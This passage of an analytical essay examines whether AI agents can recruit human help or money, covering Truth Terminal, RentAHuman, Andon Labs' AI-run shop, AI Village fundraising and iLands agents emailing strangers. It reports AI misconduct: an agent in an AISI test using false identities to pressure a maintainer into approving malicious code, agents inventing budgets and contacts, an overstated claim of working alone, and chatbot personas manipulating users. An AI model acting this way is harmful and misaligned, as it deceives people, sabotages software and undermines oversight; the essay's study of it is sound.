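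The buyer probably paid less than the $25 million in Amaral's title, because buyers who accept limits on reselling usually want a discount. Fartcoin stood at $1.45 on 23 January after a 13 per cent fall, so it would have been about $1.67 before, and 15 million coins at that price are worth $25 million. Even at half that value, the sale would have brought in 250 times as much as Andreessen gave.

Some of the proceeds probably went into more GOAT. CoinGape reports that a large holder swapped $1.2 million of Fartcoin for 3.07 million GOAT, and many traders suspected that people connected with the bot were behind the swap. Together with the earlier 1.93 million, that makes 5 million, or 0.5 per cent of all GOAT, which is the share Vasileva says the bot held.

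### Who chose the posts and who held the keys

Ayrey insisted that the bot had written all its posts itself, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. Sceptics pointed to spelling mistakes as a sign of a human author. Ayrey replied that language models imitate text, including its typing errors, which is a reasonable answer because the model was trained on his own chats.

But Ayrey also told Agnew that he selects among the branches of text the model generates and steers towards the novel ones. He said in October 2024 that he had deleted only two posts, and later told Pirate Wires that he didn't let the bot tweet some things. If a model generates ten continuations and one praises a coin, the person who picks it is as responsible for the endorsement as the model is. The Information reports that Ayrey did not prompt the endorsement of GOAT. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked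 a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* more cautiously calls the choice "apparently independent". Ayrey may not have asked for the endorsement, but he was watching the account and could have stopped it.

Ayrey had complete control of the money. In October 2024 he announced that he managed the wallet and would leave its holdings alone until there was an open way to decide what to do with them. After GOAT took off, the bot apparently still couldn't see its own balance, because Ayrey was only planning to add that feature. On 23 October Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked whether the bot's creator fully controlled the wallet and offered the bot one of its own, according to IQ.wiki.

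The bot might not have kept its fortune for long if it had been able to spend it. Pirate Wires reports that it repeatedly offered Ayrey all its memecoin money. It also once posted about a coin because a user had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave. Ayrey eventually added a filter to reduce its dealings with cryptocurrency traders.

### The foundation

The donations created a legal problem for Ayrey. CryptoRank reports that a review found him responsible for the wallet and the bot's intellectual property. Protos argues that he also had to obey the rules on advertising and promoting investments. Vasileva reports that lawyers looked for a way to assign the coins to the bot without giving Ayrey an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. If a tax office had taxed all $43 million as his income at New Zealand's top rate of 39 per cent, he would have owed nearly $17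 million, which he could have raised only by selling coins that few people would buy.

In January 2025 he announced a foundation to hold the wallet and the intellectual property. It could hire staff, make grants and buy computer chips, and it could sign contracts for the bot through human custodians. He also assembled a council of people to act as the bot's agents and advocates. He called these arrangements short-term, and his goal for 2025 was to make the bot a "sovereign, independent entity".

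He has not reached that goal. Solana Compass's *Truth Terminal* reports that the project's roadmap still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood as a long-term aim. It adds that the wallet's value has fallen far from its peak.

The people around the AI have been able to sell coins and buy others since the start of 2025, but the software itself can't spend any of its fortune, as MDZ writes.

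### Why people gave

People who bought GOAT expected its price to rise. They bought it from one another or from Pump.fun, so none of their money went to the bot. The people who did send the bot money or coins had several motives.

Andreessen seems to have been amused. In a16z's *How An AI Bot Became a Crypto Millionaire* (2024), an episode of his podcast with his partner Ben Horowitz, one of the hosts called GOAT a coin with "no underlying value" and admitted that he was always on the verge of laughing. The $50,000 grant also cost Andreessen very little, since to someone with a billion dollars it is what $5 is to someone with $100,000. According to Protos, he certainly knew the money was going to Ayrey, and both men played up the joke. Andreessen denied any connection with GOAT, but a story about an AI growing rich on cryptocurrency was good publicity for a firm like his.

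People who made or held other memecoins could hope to profit from the attention. Suppose a man has coins quoted at $400 and sends half to the bot. If a mention by the bot raises the price tenfold, the half he kept is quoted at $2,000. If the bot doesn't mention the coin, he has lost $200 on paper, though he might not have been able to sell the coins for that much anyway. Pump.fun also publicly lists each coin's holders, so the gift could advertise the coin even if the bot never posted about it.

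Curiosity about AI is harder to separate from the other motives. In July, three months before Armstrong's offer, Conor Grogan of Coinbase offered to help the bot generate a secure wallet. Both may have been curious, but helping would also have required little of them and shown off what their company could do. According to Pirate Wires, the account also appealed to people who missed the ruder internet of their youth. A person posting the same jokes would probably have raised far less, because much of the excitement was about an AI becoming a millionaire.

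### Fundraiser or mascot

Arkham thought the episode might be the start of an economy in which AI agents own wallets, hire freelancers and pay for their own servers. Some facts support the idea that an AI raised this money. In its posts, the bot asked Andreessen for money, and he sent it. By July its projects included launching a token, which one conversation on Infinite Backrooms listed as a way to raise $5 million, along with planting forests and writing fart jokes. Horowitz and Andreessen describe the bot as autonomous. Ayrey told Agnew that it had persuaded him to act on its behalf "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness".

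Ayrey was the bot's most important helper, since he gave it months of work and later a foundation. He also benefited, because other people gave him 1.25 million GOAT, which would have been worth about $1.6 million at the coin's peak, and the publicity helped his research lab, Upward Spiral. He might have done much the same for any art project that became this famous.

The donated coins look more like the work of speculators using the bot as a mascot. A stranger made GOAT, its holders pestered the bot to promote it, and Ayrey allowed the promotion. In January 2026, traders did something similar without an endorsement when they made a coin about Clawdbot, an AI assistant. Clawdbot's creator, Peter Steinberger, called any coin claiming his involvement a scam and asked them to stop harassing him. The coin lost 96 per cent of its value in a day, according to Protos' *Clawdbot creator Peter Steinberger*.

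The bot's request for a grant, which raised $50,000, is therefore better evidence that software can raise money than the millions that followed, but the grant came from one very rich man who gave it for fun. AI agents have since asked the general public for money, with far less success. The attention around Truth Terminal was valuable even to people who had no use for the chatbot. Pirate Wires reports that a man in Australia hacked Ayrey, swindled people with memecoins and gambled the money away in online casinos.

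## RentAHuman and AI agents as paying employers

Truth Terminal was rich on paper but had no way to hire anyone with the money. In February 2026 the software developer Alexander Liteplo and his cofounder, Patricia Tani, opened RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can pay people to do physical tasks. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some early tasks. An AI called "Symbient" offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign saying that an AI had paid for it. A group of AIs offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing", and another listing was for collecting a parcel from a post office.

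RentAHuman is the most direct test so far of whether strangers will work for software, though The Decoder thought the site was probably a gimmick, and some of these offers surely were gimmicks. Two studies have counted what people and agents posted there.

### From posting to payment

The person or agent posting a job describes the task, the place and the proof required. People do this on a web page, and agents can use a programming interface (API) or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Anyone who wants the job applies, and the poster picks someone or lets an agent choose. An agent can also search workers' profiles by skill, location and hourly rate, and book a person directly.

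RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the poster reviews the proof and approves the work. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, workers can receive the money in a cryptocurrency wallet (usually as stablecoins), through the payment company Stripe, or as credit on the site. Yura also promised escrow, but he held the money himself and nobody knew who he was. RentAHuman's founders use their own names and would probably lose their business if they kept workers' payments, so workers have better reason to trust them.

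### What 303 listings offered

For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026), Mehta and Deshkumar downloaded all 303 listings public on 20 February 2026, about two weeks after the site opened. The site marks each account by how its owner logs in, so they could tell which listings came through the web page and which through software. About a third, 99 listings, came through software, 47 through MCP and 52 through the API.

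This doesn't prove that an AI decided to post any of the 99. A person can write a listing and have a program submit it, or approve each listing that an agent drafts. The figure could also be too low, because an agent that uses a web browser looks like a person to the site.

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for further signs of automation. The busiest MCP account posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. Some listings from another account told workers to send their results to 127.0.0.1, the address every computer uses for itself, so the results would have gone nowhere. A person would be unlikely to write that, which suggests that a program filled in the instructions and nobody read them. But an ordinary script set up by a person could have made the same mistake.

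Half of the listings paid $25 or less per worker, and more than a third paid under $10. These figures exclude two joke listings priced at about $1 million. Few of the jobs required a worker to be physically present in a particular place. Mehta and Deshkumar count 14 that did, which they give as 8.3 per cent, although 8.3 per cent of 303 would be 25.

### Applications and hires

A listing can offer one place or several hundred. Together the 303 listings offered 12,049 places and drew 50,953 applications, and posters had filled 295 places. That gives

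295 / 12,049 ≈ 2.4 per cent of places filled

50,953 / 295 ≈ 173 applications for each place filled

In their text, Mehta and Deshkumar call the 295 "bounties", their word for listings, and conclude that 97.4 per cent of the listings were at least partly filled. This can't be right, because by their own count 168 of the 303 listings were still open and posters had cancelled another 50. They also attribute 194 of the 295 to just nine listings, so they must have been counting places.

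One of their tables gives different figures, with 29,953 applications and a fill rate of 0.8 per cent. The application count is exactly 21,000 lower than the one in the text, so one of the two is probably an error. The fill rate would make sense if the table left out the nine listings, since the other 101 filled places are 0.8 per cent of 12,049. Even using the lower count, there were about 100 applications for each place filled.

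The nine listings were mostly campaigns that paid people to follow or promote social media accounts. Through all the other listings, posters had hired about 100people in two weeks, on a site that claimed 539,000 registered workers. Reporters who counted job advertisements were probably also counting places for workers rather than separate listings. Semafor, citing Wired, reported more than 11,000 advertisements two days before Mehta and Deshkumar found 303 listings.

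Some people may have worked without being hired. One of the two researchers applied to a listing whose poster wanted followers for an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Escrow protects workers only after a poster has accepted them, and a poster who can get the work done at the application stage doesn't have to accept anyone.

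Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is common, because 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" had no filled places. That is weaker evidence than their own test, since posters can close a listing whenever they like, and some may have marked a task as completed after giving up on it or finding help elsewhere. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter who looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing, which fits the suspicion but is only one more case.

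### How many listings were abusive

To measure abuse, two coders separately read all the listings and marked those that posed a security risk. Mehta and Deshkumar then wrote seven simple screening rules, which flagged 52 listings, or 17.2 per cent. The coders had marked 51 of these as risks. The flagged listings included requests for fraudulent accounts, impersonation and fake social media engagement.

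The true share of abusive listings may be lower. Mehta and Deshkumar count only 35, or 11.6 per cent, when they sort the listings by type, and they don't explain the difference. Their definition of abuse is also broad. It includes requests to phone a public library to confirm its opening hours, and one to meet a man in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold soft drink. They cite earlier research that found abuse in about 30 per cent of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary site for hiring people, so RentAHuman's record may not be unusually bad.

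### Proof for an employer who cannot visit

An employer without a body can't check in person that work has been done. The McGovern-Allen shooting and the car burnings were both filmed for the customer, and those who post jobs on RentAHuman check work in much the same way.

For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), YeckehZaare collected 981 listings on 31 May 2026, all but one from RentAHuman, and removed advertisements and other posts that offered no task, which left 779. Two coders recorded whether each listing required any of 13 things, such as a photograph, a video or a physical action, and a third settled their disagreements.

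Almost half of the tasks involved physical action. A photograph was required in 37.1 per cent of tasks, a video in 26.6 per cent, and the use of the worker's personal account on another service in 24.4 per cent. Workers were asked to prove their identity in 30.9 per cent of tasks, although they had no reliable way to learn who was hiring them.

YeckehZaare also scored each listing from 0 to 5 for how much it asked workers to reveal or do, and 56.2 per cent scored 4 or 5, which the study calls "severe". The researcher chose that threshold without asking any workers, so the percentage doesn't measure harm. Some requirements may also be part of the job itself, such as supplying a photograph when the task is to photograph a shop front.

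The site's labels allow a rough comparison between human posters and agents.

| Requirement | All 779 listings | 676 labelled "human" | 72 labelled as an agent or bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical action | 48.5% | 44.7% | 75.0% |
| Photograph | 37.1% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Repeated work or checks | 19.4% | 17.3% | 38.9% |
| Proof of location | 10.7% | 11.7% | 2.8% |
| Purchase or receipt | 10.3% | 9.5% | 13.9% |

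The 72 listings came from only 20 names, and 30 of the listings were for research fieldwork. Leaving out a single name reverses the difference in repeated checks. It would make sense for agents to request more physical work, since they can do most other tasks themselves, but YeckehZaare treats the whole pattern as a hypothesis for a later study.

### Who posts the tasks

If the labels are right, people posted 676 of the 779 tasks, or 87 per cent. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *Hire a human*, reports this count and YeckehZaare's warning that nobody can verify the labels from public data. The labels were unreliable in February, when 300 of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 that came through software. Some of the 676 tasks may therefore have come from agents too.

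Liteplo's own account is better evidence. He told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", even though he sells the site as a place where AIs hire people and so has reason to exaggerate the AIs' role. His phrase covers different degrees of human control, since a person who uses an agent may have dictated the task or only approved it. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agents usually work for a company or a developer.

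In October 2026, the Hungarian artist Peter Weiler tried out the site by paying $70 to have someone stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job." A photograph of the scene shows how easily the site's premise can mislead people about who is hiring.

Semafor describes a better candidate for an AI that hired on its own initiative. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver some. The agent chose the errand, but people had given it the wider job and presumably the money. Mehta and Deshkumar found two other listings that read as if an agent had thought of them. An MCP account called "Clawdia" posted the one for the soft drink in Barcelona. An account called "Bubo Dangerson" posted the other, which offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a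 body." Either could be a joke by the agent's owner. Ruling that out would require the owner's instructions and the agent's records, which nobody seems to have published for any of the three cases.

### The shop that Luna manages

The best-documented case of an AI hiring staff happened outside RentAHuman, at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents behave when they run real businesses, opened the shop in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and chose whom to hire.

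Its human owners did much to make this possible. Blooloop's *Andon Market* shows that Andon Labs signed the lease. The company also owns the business and, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, legally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. Applicants therefore did not have to trust Luna with their wages. If the shop failed or Luna stopped working, staff would still have a contract with a company they could sue.

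Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said at a conference in June that its businesses have no human decision-makers, Lichtenberg reports. A dismissal in August suggests that humans do have a part in the decisions. Luna dismissed a worker for repeated lateness and other problems, and the company announced that an AI boss had fired a human for what might be the first time. By the company's own account, reported in Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai* (2026), Luna decided to do so only after Andon Labs prompted it to review the worker's record against the staff handbook. Luna then left it to a human to talk to the worker.

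Another employee told Pirate Wires that the job was the easiest he had ever had, because his manager was "a damn near non-entity". He was more worried that the shop wasn't making money. KTVU had already reported muddled work schedules and large, unnecessary orders in the first two weeks. A bored or dishonest employee could probably take advantage of a manager like this, although no such case is known at the shop.

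Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, handles hiring and stock, according to PBS's *The barista is human* (2026). Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the Swedish labour authorities. The café was less successful commercially, having taken in a little over $5,700 since mid-April, with less than $5,000 of its original budget left, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*.

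Both businesses show that current AI agents can recruit staff, from advertising a job to offering it, but not that people would take a long-term job from an agent with no company behind it. A person or company would still have to sign the lease and employ the staff, and could dismiss the agent at any time.

### Many applicants, few employers

RentAHuman has had no trouble finding workers. Liteplo claimed 10,000 users within 48 hours, and the total had reached 539,000 by 20 February. The platform's figure was more than 776,000 in July, according to JURIST, and more than 787,000 on the site's front page in early December, so growth had nearly stopped. Many of these people probably never expected to do a job; JURIST's commentator, for example, signed up mostly out of curiosity.

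Applying is a somewhat better sign of willingness than creating a profile, but it still takes little effort. Among the February listings, one drew 7,815 applications, while the median drew 29. Interest may have faded by the end of May, since only 404 of YeckehZaare's 779 tasks showed any applications. Still, many people were ready to offer their time, and often proof of their identity, to a poster they knew almost nothing about.

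There are far fewer employers. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile of the company, advertises $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. Recurring revenue normally means subscriptions, so the figure is a poor guide to how much posters paid for work. When YeckehZaare searched RentAHuman's two rivals in May, one had a single listing and the other had none. By August, the first had no open listings and the second had four. RentAHuman now promotes sign campaigns, design comparisons and product tests on its front page, all of which human customers might want.

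Agents may hire more people if their owners give them larger budgets and more freedom to spend. Workers would need little persuading, at least for small jobs. Pérez Colomé found a listing in Porto that offered €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video. The listing gave no reason and its purpose remains unclear, but somebody did the job.

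## AI agents that ask people for donations and unpaid help

Most people who applied for work on RentAHuman hoped to be paid, but AI systems have also asked people for donations, publicity and favours while offering little or nothing in return. None has received as much as Truth Terminal, which got $50,000 from a billionaire who found it amusing. People have given the others small sums, spent an evening in a park for them and, in some cases, posted online for them for months.

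### The AI Village's charity appeals

The AI Village is an experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, work towards a goal while anyone can watch. The non-profit Sage Future launched it in 2025 with backing from Open Philanthropy, according to Digital Watch's *Virtual AI agents tested in social good experiment*. Sage Future told the first four agents, which ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, to choose a charity and raise money for it.

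The agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that they raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. The total was $1,984, or about $33 for each hour they ran. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the most, setting up the donation page, posting on Twitter and sending a press release. OpenAI's o1 tried to build a reputation on Reddit so that it could post appeals there, but Reddit suspended its account for being a bot. Claude also drafted a thank-you email to donors to encourage further gifts, but made up the address to send it to.

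The donations went to established charities, so donors did not have to trust the agents with money. Donors may also have wanted to support those charities anyway. Many donors had been watching the agents work, and visitors could talk to the agents in a public chat. Some visitors were helpful, while others got the agents to watch cat videos or make video games.

In April 2026 the staff gave a new group of agents the same task for a similar number of hours. The models were much more capable but raised only $510 for Doctors Without Borders. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) reports 17 donors, so the average gift was $30. The two appeals together raised less than the $3,600 that one anonymous donor gave Bitcoin in its early days.

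Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the fall in donations mainly to the smaller audience, since viewers had been the main donors in 2025. The staff had closed the chat to humans, and an AI fundraiser was no longer a novelty. The agents also aimed most of their publicity at other AIs. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. Far fewer people seem to have noticed the appeal, so the lower total is weak evidence that people had become less willing to give.

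The agents were open about being AI. In one appeal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents and named the organization running them. Another agent claimed in its post, *How 12 AI Agents Collaborated to Raise $205 for Doctors Without Borders*, that they were working "entirely on our own", although staff had given them the task.

### Twenty-three people in a park

After the first appeal, the staff let the agents choose their next goal, and the agents proposed writing a story. The staff hinted that this was a little unambitious, and the agents combined the story with a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. This appears to be the storytelling event that Yudkowsky and Soares cite as a precedent.

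AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how much help the agents needed. They sent eight emails to venues, one of which wanted $7,500. They had no money, because OpenAI's o3 had invented the budget they were relying on. It also invented a mailing list of 93 people, which the agents spent four days looking for even though visitors repeatedly told them it did not exist. When a library did not answer an email, a visitor offered to phone it for them. AI Digest's staff eventually told the agents to forget about venues and pick a park. The staff also supplied someone to stream the event online, but left the agents to find a host.

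Finding a host turned out to be easy. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both agreed to host. Larissa Schiavo, who worked with Eleos AI Research, an organization that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, had also seen a request on Twitter and volunteered. So at least three people were willing to host unpaid, though all of them were already following the project or belonged to social circles where news of it spread.

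In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo says she helped the agents mostly out of curiosity. She also thought it might be useful later to have an example of a human earnestly helping an AI with something harmless. She was not sure the agents could benefit from her kindness. Their notes listed her as their "PRIMARY HOPE", and she admits the phrase appealed to her ego even though the flattery was probably unintentional.

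Schiavo offered her help the day before the event. The agents promised her a hosting guide that never came, and she had to send three emails asking for details. On 18 June 2025 she took a laptop and a satellite internet connection to Dolores Park in San Francisco and read the story aloud. AI Digest counted 23 people, although *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), its AI-written summary of the project, gives about 25. Schiavo says she knew most of them, including her fiancé and one of her bosses. One had flown in from Texas. The attendance therefore reflects her friendships and the existing interest in AI around San Francisco at least as much as the agents' ability to draw a crowd.

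The agents tried to thank Schiavo with a pizza but had no credit card. While they were still trying, a stranger from a running group offered three leftover cheese pizzas. She briefly wondered whether the agents had arranged it, but there is no sign that they had.

A second event in June 2026 had far more support. According to AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), the staff gave the agents a $1,000 budget and a week of Schiavo's time. She found two possible venues, signed the rental agreement for one, bought supplies and ran the evening. More than 70 people said they would come, but only 15 did, or about one in five. An AI wrote this summary too, and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies. Accepting an invitation takes almost no effort, much like creating a profile on RentAHuman.

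Nobody who attended or hosted either event took any real risk. Schiavo gave the agents much more than anyone else, but she could have gone home at any point without losing anything. Christina Chapman spent three years risking prison. Someone who will read a story to friends in a park may be no more willing than anyone else to take that kind of risk.

### The agents that needed $20

In the summer of 2026, AI agents began emailing strangers to ask for money that the agents would keep. They came from iLands, a platform built by PawLogic. *iLands launches* (2026), a PawLogic press release from late July, explains that users create agents through a phone app and that the agents can work for people or for one another. An agent keeps its earnings, but everything it does uses tokens, the platform's currency, and it goes dormant if it runs out of them.

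Tangermann (2026) reports in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the technology site Futurism received more than a dozen of these emails in six weeks. One came from an agent called Yun, which had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside iLands. Yun called looking for work "a survival mechanic" because its tokens drained with every action. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a child.

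Most of the agents were selling something, so "begging" is a slightly loose description. They offered to write articles, check facts or, in one case, sell the right to name a street. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) describes a request to advertise a five-page adventure for the game *Dungeons & Dragons*. But the emails offered very little that the recipients wanted, so the agents relied on an appeal to pity. Tangermann points out that Futurism could get AI-written articles from ChatGPT for free if it wanted them.

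Their situation was less desperate than Yun's email implied. Kaixin Tang, who founded PawLogic, gave some figures in a statement that the journalist Ernie Smith shared in a post, Smith (2026). A thousand tokens cost about $1. New agents start with between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so without earning anything they could run for

3,000 / 230 ≈ 13 days, or 10,000 / 230 ≈ 43 days

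Twenty dollars would pay for another 87 days. An agent that runs out of tokens enters what Tang calls "Deep Rest", from which it can recover, and PawLogic says the agent's records and possessions survive. Only 173 of more than 27,000 agents were in that state. Tang also said that the company was paying much of the agents' running costs. An agent might have stopped running for lack of money, but it would be wrong to call this a death.

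Tang apologized for the emails. The Russian article *Искусственный интеллект научился попрошайничать* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company's review found no platform instructions or human orchestration behind them. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, and PawLogic has an interest in it being true because it advertises agents that make their own decisions. Even if Tang is right, the company had built a system in which agents need an income and can send email, which could lead them to ask people for money without being told to.

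The total number of emails is unknown. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 30 in a few days, some asking to discuss AI consciousness and others asking for paid work. Smith received at least six in two days, and Futurism received about a dozen. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) suggests there were many more. PawLogic added an unsubscribe button after the complaints.

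No one is known to have paid in response to the emails. Yun reported that its listing had received no orders in 26 days. A few people may have paid without saying so, since someone who sent an agent $20 would have had less reason to write about it than an irritated editor. But the agents made it plain that they were AIs, often in the subject line, and the known recipients mostly treated the emails as spam. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith objected that the bots were trying to cover their own running costs by taking his job.

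Other agents have asked for even less. One called Pip posted an appeal for $1 to keep it running, complaining that freelance sites demand identity checks and that every way of getting ordinary money needs a human. In September the security expert Bruce Schneier received an email from an agent whose operator had given it a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) says the operator's rules forbade the agent to forge documents or borrow the operator's identity. It therefore couldn't use the methods that North Korea's remote workers had used to get paid, and had to find somebody who would deal with it as an AI.

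### Personas whose users post for them

Some chatbot users have given much more of their time than anyone gave the AI Village. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people who came to believe they had "awakened" a persona, a character with its own name and manner, in a chatbot. The chatbot was usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, and the cases became common in April 2025.

Typically, the user posts an introduction on Reddit together with a long manifesto by the persona. The user then posts less about their earlier interests, and the persona writes more and more of the posts. Many users go on to start a project the persona suggested, such as setting up a forum or website, campaigning for AI rights, or publishing "seeds", which are prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some save a description of the persona so it can continue on another company's model.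 Moderators of ordinary forums usually removed the posts quickly, but Lopez found that this did little to discourage the users.

Lopez gathered the cases by hand, without AI assistance, by reading what she calls "hundreds if not thousands" of possible accounts on Reddit and a few other sites. Her post doesn't say how many of them fitted the pattern. A total would be hard to produce, because a search of public posts misses anyone who helps a persona in private, and one enthusiast may run several accounts or be playing a game. She also had to judge each case from posts that an AI had often written, and she did not interview a sample of users. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) disputes two of her claims but credits her with studying the subject in more depth than anybody else had.

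Such users would be rare even by a generous guess of 2,000 cases. Lopez estimates that ChatGPT has 190 million daily users, so that would be about one in 95,000. On a service that large, a persona could still have many helpers if it could organize them.

Nobody is known to have given the personas the goal of spreading. Lopez thinks they most likely developed self-perpetuating behaviour by accident, though she takes seriously the possibility that some of it was deliberate. Users also did a lot to bring it about. In the few full conversations she found, many users had started with a seed someone else had published, and they often wanted the persona to appear.

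These users knew they were talking to a chatbot, but many believed it was conscious and needed their help. A commenter on the post argued that they were misguided altruists and that "parasite" was the wrong word, because anyone who believed a sentient being was in trouble might post odd messages on its behalf. Lopez replied that a parasite can harm a willing host. She agreed that many users acted out of altruism or curiosity, but thought the personas had also inflated their sense of their own importance. A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that the comparison with parasites has so far been used mostly to describe the cases, and asks what it would predict.

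Lopez considers most of the relationships between users and personas harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. She says the effects ranged from preventing suicide to causing it. She found that drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism were common among the people affected. START's findings about QAnon offenders are similar and have the same weakness, since people who post about their troubles are easier to find.

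Many users stopped helping when the chatbot told them too obvious a lie. Others lost interest after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, although OpenAI restored it within days after users protested. Some users helped for months, but nearly all of their help was text. The projects were also vague. Lopez describes the personas' plans for a new civilization as "very silly", and posting manifestos about spirals did not advance any of these plans.

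### The maintainer who said no

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave an agent a cybersecurity challenge and access to the live internet, with some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August according to Cyber Daily, says that the agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer recognized that the code was malicious and refused.

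AISI set the challenge but never told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI is still unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the situation was a fictional test. The maintainer had even less information, because the false identities concealed who was asking.

Invented users had put similar pressure on Lasse Collin in the xz case, but only after Jia Tan had spent months earning his trust. AISI's agent was active for four days at most, so this maintainer owed the strangers nothing and could read the code they wanted approved. Refusing took little more than the time needed to check the code. But AISI warns that only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome in several of the incidents it found.

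## What separated the cases that worked from those that failed

Money does not explain which hidden actors got help. Satoshi Nakamoto recruited his programmers while his coins were almost worthless, and Truth Terminal had a wallet reportedly worth $43 million but could not hire anyone. The table compares what each actor received and why people cooperated. Many of the figures are estimates, and LockBit's total comes from an indictment that prosecutors have not yet proved.

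| Actor | Money obtained | Money usefully spent | Help received | Helpers' reason | What made the bargain credible | People with bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satoshi Nakamoto | About 1.1 million bitcoins, nearly all unspent | At least $1,000 of a $3,600 donation | Code, a website, computing power | Belief in the project, new coins | Anyone could run the code | Satoshi, Malmi, Andresen |
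| LockBit | At least $500 million in ransoms | Mostly unknown | Attacks on companies | 80% of each ransom | Affiliates held the ransom, the operator held the decryptor | The administrator, 194 affiliates |
| North Korean remote workers | $17.1 million through Christina Chapman | $176,850 in her fees | Receiving laptops and wages | Fees | The prospect of more fees | The workers, Chapman and other hosts |
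| "Jia Tan" | None known | None known | Control of xz | Collin needed a reliable volunteer | Months of good code | Unknown |
| Bybit hackers | $1.5 billion | Unknown | Laundering | A share of the money | More stolen coins to come | The hackers, brokers abroad |
| Besa Mafia | About €500,000 | Fees for favourable posts | Publicity, perhaps some burned cars, no known killing | Fees | Small jobs with visible results | Five men arrested in Romania |
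| Q | None known | None known | Oaths, videos, publicity | Belief | Q promised no payment | An unknown author, named promoters |
| Truth Terminal | A $50,000 grant, coins quoted at up to $43 million | At least $1,000, for an image generator | Gifts, publicity | Amusement, speculation | Ayrey held the wallet under his own name | Andy Ayrey |
| Agents on RentAHuman | Their owners' budgets | Mostly small fees | Errands, photographs, online promotion | Pay, curiosity | Escrow run by a named company | The agents' owners |
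| AI Village agents | $2,494 for charity | None; the charities received it | Donations, hosting an event | Interest in AI, the charities' work | Established charities took the money | Sage Future's staff, Larissa Schiavo |

Both the successful and the unsuccessful actors had people behind them. They differed more in how much their helpers and customers had to take on trust. Satoshi's helpers could test his program, and LockBit's affiliates collected the ransom themselves, but Besa Mafia's customers had only Yura's word that a hitman existed.

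### When a stranger will work, and when he will pay

A worker takes a job from a stranger if he expects to gain more from it than from doing something else. Let *W* be the pay, *p* the chance that it arrives, *q* the chance of arrest, *L* what an arrest would cost him and *A* the value of the next best use of his time. He accepts if

*p* × *W* − *q* × *L* > *A*

A buyer who has to pay in advance risks the price *P* on work that is worth *V* to him, with a chance *d* that anyone delivers it. He pays if

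*d* × *V* > *P*

Every number in the next table is invented except the two prices, which are the amount Peter Weiler paid for a sign-holder in Budapest and the amount Yura often quoted for a murder.

| | Holding a sign | Contract killing |
|---|---|---|
| Price, all of which goes to the worker (*P* and *W*) | $70 | $10,000 |
| Chance that the pay arrives (*p*) | 90% | 100% |
| Chance of arrest (*q*) | 0% | 30% |
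| Cost of an arrest (*L*) | $0 | $2 million |
| Next best use of the time (*A*) | $40 | $0 |
| **Worker's expected gain** | **$63, so he accepts** | **−$590,000, so he refuses** |
| Value to the buyer (*V*) | $100 | $50,000 |
| Chance of delivery (*d*) | 85% | 1% |
| **Buyer's expected value** | **$85, so he pays** | **$500, so he keeps his money** |

The sign-holder would still accept if he thought he had only a 60 per cent chance of being paid. For the killer, even a 1 per cent chance of arrest would mean an expected loss of $20,000, twice his fee. If the chance of arrest were 30 per cent, he would want more than $600,000. A customer who thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that the killing would be carried out would pay that much in advance only if the death were worth more than $60 million to him, so no realistic price would suit them both.

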